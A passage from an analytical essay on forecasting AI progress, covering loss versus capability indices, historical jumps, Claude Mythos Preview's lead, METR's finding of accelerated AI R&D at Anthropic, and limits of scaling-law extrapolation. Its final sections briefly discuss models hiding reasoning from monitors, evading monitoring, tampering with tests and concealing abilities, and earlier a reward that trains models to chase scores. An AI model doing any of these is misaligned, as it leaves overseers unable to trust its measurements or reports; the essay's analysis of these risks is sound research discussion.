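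He made the point by comparing loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones. The table gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
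| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3, so a loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own test but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on the index.

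These figures don't show that o3 is 17% more capable than GPT-4o, because the index has no true zero. The size of the 22-point gap also depends on the logistic curve. But the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 depends on neither a true zero nor the curve. One model has the lower loss and the other has the higher index score, and stretching either scale would not change that. This comparison is therefore the most secure part of Kaplan's argument.

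The ranking itself is still open to question. Models trained to reason will do better on an index made up largely of maths, coding and reasoning tests, while GPT-4.5 might do better on one that gives more weight to general knowledge. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones. This matters more for comparisons between the two companies than for comparisons among OpenAI's models.

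Pachocki could reply that loss measures a model's potential before later training draws it out. GPT-4.5 did not go through the training that made o3 a strong reasoner, and might have beaten o3 if it had. Kaplan's conclusion is consistent with this. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as writing that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A regulator setting a safety limit needs the upper bound to know how capable a model could become.

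Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily manipulate loss once a limit was based on it. According to 机器之心, a developer could make its loss look worse by changing the last stage of pretraining or using a different training objective, without weakening the finished model. Customers don't choose models for their low loss, so the developer would sacrifice almost nothing. To look worse on a capability index, it would have to release a worse product or lie about its results. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can train a model to get high scores instead of doing what its developers want.

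The relationship between loss and the capability index also changes over time. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Loss has real units, so it is correct to say that it has been falling seven times as fast. But 机器之心 reports that METR saw no comparable acceleration in the capability index, so it doesn't follow that AI is improving seven times as fast.

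Kaplan still thinks that loss reflects capability far better than training compute does. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and he attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. This is a problem for the version of the pessimistic argument that uses multiples of compute instead of capability. Compute is easy to multiply, but new abilities can now appear without a large increase in it. A pessimist can accept this but conclude that counting operations gives even less warning than before.

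### Multiplying the cost of a fixed result

Multiples work better for comparing the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI uses its index this way to study how better software reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If an old method needs 10^25 operations to reach a certain score and a new one needs 10^24, the new method is ten times as efficient at reaching that score. This calculation only requires that the two methods produce equally capable models, so the index doesn't need equal intervals or a true zero.

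The same approach works for money and time. For example, the cost of passing a particular exam may have fallen to a tenth, or a model may fix a particular fault in a fifth of the time an engineer needs. The multiple applies only to the chosen level of performance, since a method that is ten times as efficient at producing a mediocre model may be only twice as efficient at producing an excellent one.

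| Yardstick | What may be multiplied | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Correct answers, or mistakes, on that test | Skill in the subject |
| Elo rating | Nothing, though differences convert into odds | The rating |
| Bradley-Terry strength | Odds of winning one kind of contest | Skill at anything beyond winning it |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | The compute or money needed to reach a given score | The score, or capability in general |
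| METR's time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time | Ability, or the share of a job that a model can do |
| Money | Prices, wages and revenue | The ability that earned them |
| Loss | The space needed to store a given text | Capability, or the share of avoidable error removed while the minimum is unknown |

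## Whether frontier AI has jumped ahead of its own trend

In the debate over emergent abilities, a jump is a sudden improvement from one model size to the next. Progress can also jump over time, when the best AI improves more in a few months than it used to in a year. Either can happen without the other. An ability that appears abruptly at a certain size can still arrive on schedule if companies enlarge their models in small, regular steps. If a company suddenly uses fifty times its usual compute, abilities that grow smoothly with size will jump on a chart of scores by date. People preparing for dangerous abilities need to know about jumps over time, because it takes months to fix software, train staff or pass a law.

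### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for jumps of this kind in the history of technology. Its researchers took successive records on some measure, such as the height of the tallest structure, and fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to them. They then worked out how far ahead of schedule each new record was:

years ahead = (new record − record expected by that date) / (expected gain per year)

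For an exponential trend, the formula uses the logarithms of the records.

The figures for nuclear weapons in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) show how the method works. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. At the earlier rate, reaching that level would have taken about 3 million years if progress were linear, or about 5,600 years if it were exponential. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve, but either way the jump equalled far more than a century of earlier progress.

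AI Impacts found ten clear jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 that were smaller or less clear. Five of the 53 were clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. The other 48 were at least ten years ahead of the fitted curve, but the earlier records were so erratic that this meant little. Because Grace and her colleagues were searching for jumps, these numbers don't measure how often technology jumps in general.

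How far the SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, jumped ahead of its trend depends on the curve used. The ship weighed about five times as much as any before it and was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and approaches infinity at a fixed date, here the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend.

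A hyperbola that becomes infinite in ten years reaches five times its present height in eight. A ship five times larger than this trend predicts is therefore eight years early, and even a ship a million times larger is less than ten years early. Measured in years, almost any jump can look small against a hyperbola, though the hyperbola may also be a bad forecast. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

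The choice of measure matters just as much. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic counts as a huge jump because AI Impacts measured the time needed to send 140 characters. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

Some jumps can also be predicted by tracking a different measure. For about eighty years, the speed record for crossing the Atlantic improved gradually as ships got faster. In 1919 an aeroplane made the crossing non-stop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they didn't affect the record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace makes a similar point about the first intercontinental missiles. Someone who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted a sudden jump in the speed of transatlantic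 weapons.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Estimates of how far ahead of the trend it was range from a few weeks to more than half a year.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues for a large jump, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months. The title's figure of over eight months comes from a trend that Anthropic fitted, in which progress after Opus 4.6 was 4.28 times as fast as before, so two months equal 8.6 months at the old rate. But when Anthropic started the faster period one model earlier, with Opus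 4.5, progress was only 1.86 times as fast.

Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* puts the model five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but only one or two months ahead of the trend for all companies. The range for the second estimate includes or nearly includes zero. The two results are compatible because Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals.

The mix of tests also affects the estimated lead. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models are better at software, and worse at maths, than their overall scores suggest. An index with more software tests will therefore tend to give them higher scores. When Point Estimate replaced one software benchmark with a better one and added a few other tests, its estimate of the lead rose from one month to two.

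Mythos Preview's most impressive score, ten months ahead of the trend, was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. It is also the least reliable score. OpenAI had found serious faults in about 82 of the test's 500 problems. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. It may have memorised some answers, although Anthropic denies that memorisation was the main reason for its improvement.

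The estimates for cybersecurity differ even more.

| Estimate | Mythos Preview | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Point Estimate, May 2026 | 0.75 months ahead | 1.4 months ahead |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5) |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains much of the difference. Some tests, including one by Microsoft that Point Estimate relied on, used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version partners received in April was much better. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated network attack that no model had completed when Point Estimate published its analysis.

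Epoch AI and Point Estimate also disagree about how to interpret results on CyberGym, a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Point Estimate considers these similar scores the strongest evidence against a large jump, because the test seemed to leave room for higher ones. Epoch AI suspects that unclear instructions make much higher scores impossible, in which case two models of very different ability could score nearly the same. Later, harder benchmarks did show a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

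Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing because it draws on those harder tests and on results for the April version. But it mostly measures one skill, turning a known weakness in software into a working attack. Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also far ahead at finding weaknesses. The number of serious weaknesses recorded by 21 organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl, a heavily tested piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

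The date assigned to each model affects all these estimates. Point Estimate dated other models by when the public could use them, but had to date Mythos Preview by its announcement. If a model is two months ahead of the trend when announced and goes on sale two months later, dating it by its release would put it exactly on trend.

Even if Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, the lead may not last. Nine days later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about one point above the old trend, well within the margin of error. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd called Mythos a single data point and suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its lead. If so, Mythos was better than expected for its release date, but not necessarily for its training compute. Anthropic attributed the gain to research advances that its staff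 had made without much help from AI, but kept the details secret.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

One advance can also begin a period of faster progress. Scientists thought theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvins, but in 1987 they found one that worked above 90 kelvins. By 1988 the record was about 125. Grace describes this as a change in the rate of progress as much as a single jump.

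According to Epoch AI, AI progress sped up in 2024. The best score on its capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI also reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

These changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, about five months after the change in the index. The index is also very uncertain for models from before 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had described capability as rising in a straight line.

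Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the claim more carefully. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier scores, checked how well each predicted the later ones, then repeated this with more of the data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

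Several other accelerating curves, including hyperbolas in some cases, did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate of growth. As with the *Great Eastern*, a new model that is months ahead of a straight line may be right on trend if the true curve is a hyperbola.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and companies have not focused on training them for these conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

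Some sceptics suspect that the 2024 acceleration comes from changes in the tests. AI researchers switch to new tests as models master the old ones, and if a new test's scale has smaller units, steady progress will seem to speed up after the switch. In the same way, a room heated at a steady rate would seem to warm faster if someone switched to a thermometer with smaller degrees.

Epoch AI's index links old and new benchmarks through models tested on both. This works only if benchmark scores always follow the same S-shaped curve as capability increases.

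METR doesn't seem to have the same problem, because it measures tasks by how long they take people. But its results also depend on which tasks it includes. When METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in early 2026, it estimated faster recent progress than before. Its tasks, like most of those in Epoch AI's index, are easy to check automatically, and companies have trained their models heavily on such work. The two measures could therefore agree because they share a bias.

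The sceptics have shown that the two measures are not independent evidence, but they have not shown that the acceleration is an illusion. The maths index and the time horizon scale their tasks differently, and both show the acceleration. The most likely explanation is that AI did start improving faster at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and maths. There is much less evidence about other work.

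### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

AI progress may have sped up again in late 2025, but the best early evidence was too noisy to confirm it. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that Understanding AI concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

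The main new evidence was a series of models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The internal models make that explanation much less plausible.

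They also help settle which April estimate was the better guide. Anthropic's fit with the faster period starting at Opus 4.5 gave a speed-up of 1.86, close to METR's later result. The fit starting at Opus 4.6 gave 4.28, well outside METR's range. Mythos Preview now looks more like an early part of a lasting acceleration than the start of a fourfold one.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly to assist staff rather than to work alone. This estimate is much less certain than the speed-up itself. In informal polls, employees with access to the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People tend to answer such polls quickly, and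 completing some tasks 12 times as fast doesn't mean a company develops models 12 times as fast.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two reasons why METR might have overestimated the speed-up. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. For example, if Anthropic had usually improved by 20 points a year but by only 15 in the comparison period, an improvement of 30 points a year would double the recent rate but exceed the usual rate by only 50%.

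Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR, which saw the company's confidential data, judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

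Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks misrepresent both the level and the pace of AI progress. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in everyday work than in METR's tests. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

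Naam's finding is compatible with METR's, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic and METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Both could be true if AI is improving quickly at work that computers can check and more slowly at the rest. That would be somewhat reassuring to people worried about a general jump in ability, but less so to those worried about hacking, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked.

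### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

AI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and hundreds of other results by October, surprised most forecasters, but that alone doesn't show that AI had jumped ahead of its trend. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* uses AI's part in settling an 87-year-old problem to illustrate Anthropic's doubled pace, but one famous result can't show how fast a company's models are improving.

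On the most obvious measure, the number of famous problems AI has solved, the autumn results were far off trend. AI Impacts' formula can't be used to calculate how far, because it divides by the expected gain per year on the old trend. That gain was zero, since AI had solved no Millennium problem before.

In August, shortly before the burst, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined the trend in less famous results. It concluded from public records that the discovery of software weaknesses had accelerated sharply and that mathematical discovery had accelerated "somewhat". METR warned that progress in maths is harder to measure objectively, and that AI companies might have unpublished discoveries. Part of the autumn burst may therefore reflect when companies chose to announce their results.

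Test scores give a less dramatic, or at least less certain, picture. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. Scores can't go above 100%, so a fairer measure is the odds of a correct answer, which rose about 23-fold in those nine months. Whether that was fast depends on where the earlier trend starts, because the best score jumped from 2% to about 25% in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's result.

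| Score taken as the start of 2025 | Growth in the odds during 2025 | How far ahead of trend in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33-fold | About 2 months |
| 25% | 2-fold | About 3.8 years |

The last column applies AI Impacts' formula to the logarithm of the odds. A trend drawn through two points is unreliable, but the example shows how much the result depends on whether o3's improvement belongs to the old trend or comes before it. A few faulty questions can also change the odds greatly near the top of the scale.

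Epoch AI's maths index would be a better measure because it combines several benchmarks. It had already shown reasoning models improving faster than earlier ones, so a forecaster in April could have expected rapid progress in maths to continue. If the models behind the autumn results are close to the trend line for reasoning models, their mathematical skill grew about as expected, even though the discoveries came as a shock. If they are well above the line, their skill also jumped ahead of the trend.

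Discoveries can jump even when skill improves gradually, much as aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, then broke it as soon as they had the range. A model that can do 90% of a proof hasn't solved the problem, but a small improvement may be enough to finish it. If many open problems need about the same level of skill, a model that reaches that level can solve many of them within weeks.

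Mathematicians often can't tell how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it, whereas an engineer in 1910 knew how far an aeroplane had to fly to cross the Atlantic. Even a perfect forecast of AI's mathematical skill would therefore not have given the date of the first famous proof. Researchers could measure the next such advance more reliably by fixing a list of open problems now and giving every new model that list and the same computing budget. The number solved would then depend less on how much a company spent or when it chose to publish.

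## Whether more growth makes prediction harder

According to the pessimistic argument, both the amount of growth and the novelty of what it brings make AI unpredictable, so a model ten thousand times the size of today's would be much harder to predict than one ten times the size. This claim has to be about training compute, because "ten thousand times" has no clear meaning when applied to capability. The question is then how much less accurate forecasts become as researchers extrapolate further beyond the models they have already tested.

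### Extrapolating a law that holds

Suppose a developer trains six models with 10^20, 10^21 and so on up to 10^25 operations, and measures the avoidable error of each, which is the part of its loss above the lowest possible value. If the developer knows that lowest value and loss follows a simple scaling law, the avoidable error falls in a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. Real models scatter a little around the line. If s is the typical size of that scatter, the standard error, which measures how far off the fitted line is likely to be, is

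standard error = s · √(1/6 + (x − 22.5)² / 17.5)

Here x is the power of ten (26 for 10^26), 22.5 is its average for the six models, and 17.5 is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The last column of the table assumes a scatter of 2%.

| Training compute | Growth beyond the largest model tested | Standard error | With 2% scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10-fold | 0.93s | 1.9% |
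| 10^29 | 10,000-fold | 1.6s | 3.2% |
| 10^35 | 10-billion-fold | 3.0s | 6.0% |

More growth makes the forecast less accurate, but only slowly. The error for a ten-billion-fold increase is just over three times the error for a tenfold increase, because the error depends on the number of orders of magnitude rather than on the multiple itself.

These figures assume that the straight line continues forever. The formula has no term for the chance that the line bends, so the true uncertainty at 10^35 is larger than 6%, and nobody can calculate how much larger from the six models alone. Many published forecasts give no uncertainty range at all. According to *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), most existing methods produce only a single best estimate of the curve.

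### How far loss has followed its law

A ten-thousandfold increase in compute does not by itself prevent accurate prediction. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale, and OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

People have still drawn wrong conclusions from regular curves. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should enlarge their models much faster than their training data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow at the same rate, so several of the largest early language models had been trained on too little text. Researchers have since traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters to count, and these details matter most in small models.

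Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how much researchers can learn from very small models, which many had dismissed as unreliable. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. The results depended mainly on hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. When the team tried only four combinations of these settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations they saw a rough law, and with 256 the law was accurate.

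Small models need this long search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. In this respect growth makes prediction easier, because a larger model's loss depends less on which settings its developers choose.

The laws extrapolated successfully over about one order of magnitude. To examine longer extrapolations, Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of training runs. The fits agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mostly because they implied different minimum losses. Researchers can't estimate the minimum loss reliably until loss begins to level off.

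The next table illustrates the problem using two invented scaling laws. Law A has a floor of 1.8 and law B has a floor of 1.7. Between 10^20 and 10^25 operations, they differ by at most about 0.02, so modest noise could hide which is correct.

| Training compute | Loss under law A | Loss under law B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 2.100 | 2.100 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 2.027 | 2.016 | 0.011 |
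| 10^29 | 1.899 | 1.856 | 0.043 |
| 10^35 | 1.819 | 1.738 | 0.081 |

An unknown floor can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the layers that rescale the numbers passing through a model. One position gave better results at the sizes they tested. When they estimated a separate floor for each design, the other position appeared to do better at sizes beyond those tested. When they assumed that both had the same floor, the first stayed ahead. They chose the first, partly because they trusted the curves most at sizes close to those they had tested.

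They conclude that small experiments can show how a design behaves as it grows, but that researchers shouldn't simply extend the curve. Their approach also requires the training data to stay the same. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities at the same loss. New data breaks that link, so even a correct forecast of loss would be less useful for predicting what a model can do.

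### When the law breaks

Scores on particular tasks are less regular than loss, and no simple power law can describe one that stays flat and then rises, or gets worse before it improves. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws together at points they call breaks. With one break it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

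Here y could be a model's error rate on a task and x the amount of compute or data. The constant a is the limit y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ sets its slope before the break. The constant d is where the break happens, c is the change in slope, and f controls how gradual the change is.

Whether anyone gets a warning depends largely on f. The table compares a gentle break with a sharp one, with invented values and c set to 1. It shows how far the error, measured above its limit, has fallen below the old trend.

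| Scale | Gentle break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the way to the break | 9% | almost exactly 0% |
| Halfway to the break | 33% | 0.01% |
| At the break | 50% | 7% |
| Twice as far | 67% | 50% |
| Ten times as far | 91% | 90% |

The two curves end in nearly the same place. A developer whose models reach halfway to the gentle break would already see that the old trend was failing. Halfway to the sharp break, however, the curve differs from the old trend by only one part in ten thousand, which a scatter of 2% would hide.

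Caballero and colleagues found this limit in an experiment. They trained a small network to add four-digit numbers, varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008, and averaged the results over more than a thousand random seeds at each size. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only by including results from networks trained on at least 720 examples, well past that point.

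They then repeated the exercise with noise-free simulated results, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, and still needed results from at least 415 examples. Training more small networks would therefore not have solved the problem. A different measurement might have solved it, since Howe's alarm, which tracked an attention head instead of the score, predicted when networks would learn to copy.

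When the data did include the region around a break, the formula worked well. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler ones, and it gave the most accurate forecasts on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. On one task, it accurately predicted performance at more than 100,000 times the scale of the data it was fitted to. These forecasts are much better evidence for the formula than a close fit would be, because with enough breaks it can fit almost any smooth curve.

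So a forecast can succeed across five orders of magnitude and fail across a factor of two, depending mostly on whether there is a sharp break in between. The possibility of sharp breaks is a better argument than statistical error for thinking that more growth makes prediction harder, because more growth has more chances to cross a break. If there were a 10% chance of a sharp break in each order of magnitude, the chance of at least one would be 34% over four orders and 65% over ten. Nobody knows the true rate, and it probably differs between abilities.

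A break also makes older results less useful. Caballero and colleagues found that data from well before a sharp break often did not improve forecasts of results after it. If a developer could use only the three largest of the six models in the first example, the standard error would rise from 0.93s to 1.5s at 10^26 and from 3.0s to 7.8s at 10^35.

### Small gains near the floor

OpenAI's Pachocki says that as models approach the lowest achievable loss, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, even an accurate forecast of loss may become less useful as models near that limit.

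To illustrate the effect on forecasts with an invented example, suppose that the floor is 0.60 and that every halving of the avoidable error brings a leap of similar importance. The first leap might take loss from 0.80 to 0.70, the next to 0.65, and the third to 0.625. If a developer forecasts a loss of 0.80 and the model reaches 0.78, the forecast misses by about a seventh of a leap. The same miss of 0.02 equals three-quarters of a leap at a forecast of 0.65, and more than two leaps at 0.625. A forecaster who predicted loss as accurately as before would therefore predict ability much less accurately.

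However, leaps wouldn't necessarily come faster as compute grows. Under a simple scaling law, each halving of the avoidable error takes the same multiple of compute (about 316 in law A above). So the leaps would arrive at regular intervals on a logarithmic scale of compute, even as the reductions in loss between them became tiny. Prediction is difficult because progress is measured in loss and the floor is unknown.

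Pachocki may also be wrong about the leaps. Some of the last avoidable error could come from obscure facts that a model needs only once in a billion tokens, and learning them would add little to its intelligence. Or it could come from rare steps of reasoning that matter a great deal in a proof or a cyberattack but hardly affect the average error. The model at 0.76 did groundbreaking mathematics, which is some evidence for the second possibility, though better training after pretraining may partly explain it.

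### When better methods replace more compute

All these forecasts are based on growth in compute, but Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models suggests that compute is no longer the main source of new ability. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some of the 2026 Claude models were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

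This has already caused trouble for regulators who use compute to decide which models need attention. Anthropic once supported a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point for California's rules. McCandlish now says this threshold alone can miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers.

Researchers can try to keep compute as the yardstick by estimating, as Epoch AI does, how much more efficient the new methods are. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations. The company never trained a 2025-style model with that much compute, so it has to get that figure by extrapolating the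 curve for the 2025 methods.

The gain also depends on the size of the model. Davidson imagines that mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, is 1.1 times as efficient as the usual design at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer who tested it only on small models would expect a 10% gain in efficiency and miss most of the benefit for large models.

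Uncertainty about methods can be much larger than the statistical error in the first example. Suppose loss follows law A, and nobody knows whether next year's methods will be three times or thirty times as efficient as this year's. A thirtyfold gain would leave 24% less avoidable error than a threefold gain, whereas the standard error of the line at 10^26 was only 1.9%. Forecasters used to need only the planned size of a training run, but now they also have to guess what researchers will discover.

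Compute still matters because researchers need it to test their ideas. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

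pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

Doubling labour, which here includes work done by AI, speeds up progress by 46% if compute for experiments stays the same, and by 100% if that compute doubles too. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to under half. The exponents are assumptions, so the result only illustrates how much compute could matter.

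OpenAI's experience also suggests that the two are hard to separate. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in the company's loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI helped design the newest models. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, but thezvi doubts this.

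### Taking short steps

A developer working up from models trained with 10^25 operations to one with 10^35 can train and test a model at every order of magnitude along the way. The standard error for the last step is then about 0.54s, compared with 3.0s for predicting the final model directly from the 10^25 models. Total growth is the same in both cases, so it doesn't by itself make prediction harder. If the law holds, the difficulty comes from the size of the untested step.

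Short steps help less with sharp breaks. In the earlier table, a fourfold step could take a developer from just before the break, where the old trend still fit perfectly, to a point where the error was half what that trend predicted. If each model were 1.4 times as large as the last, the departures from the trend might be 0.3%, 7%, 29% and 49%. The developer would probably miss the first, but the second would stand out from a scatter of 2% before most of the change had happened. Few companies could afford to train so many large models, though they could test saved copies during each training run.

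A small increase in compute can still produce a large increase in ability if methods have improved in the meantime. Kaplan therefore wants companies to measure finished models. According to IT之家, his proposals include a capability index that reflects reinforcement learning, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants companies to host outside auditors and to wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor.

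Anthropic has begun to do the last of these. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. It also describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The article objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it follows its own rule. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which work counts as safety research.

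Even a long pause is useful only if the tests work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Kaplan acknowledges a related problem, that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan thinks developers can still catch particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test, if they improve the monitoring models as the monitored ones grow.

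If growth makes models better at hiding what they can do, that would be a more serious problem for prediction than the widening error of a fitted line. Forecasting in short steps works because each new measurement corrects the last forecast. If models hide their abilities, the measurements can be wrong too, and a developer could take very short steps and still get a smooth but misleading curve.

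## Whether dispositions and group behaviour can be predicted

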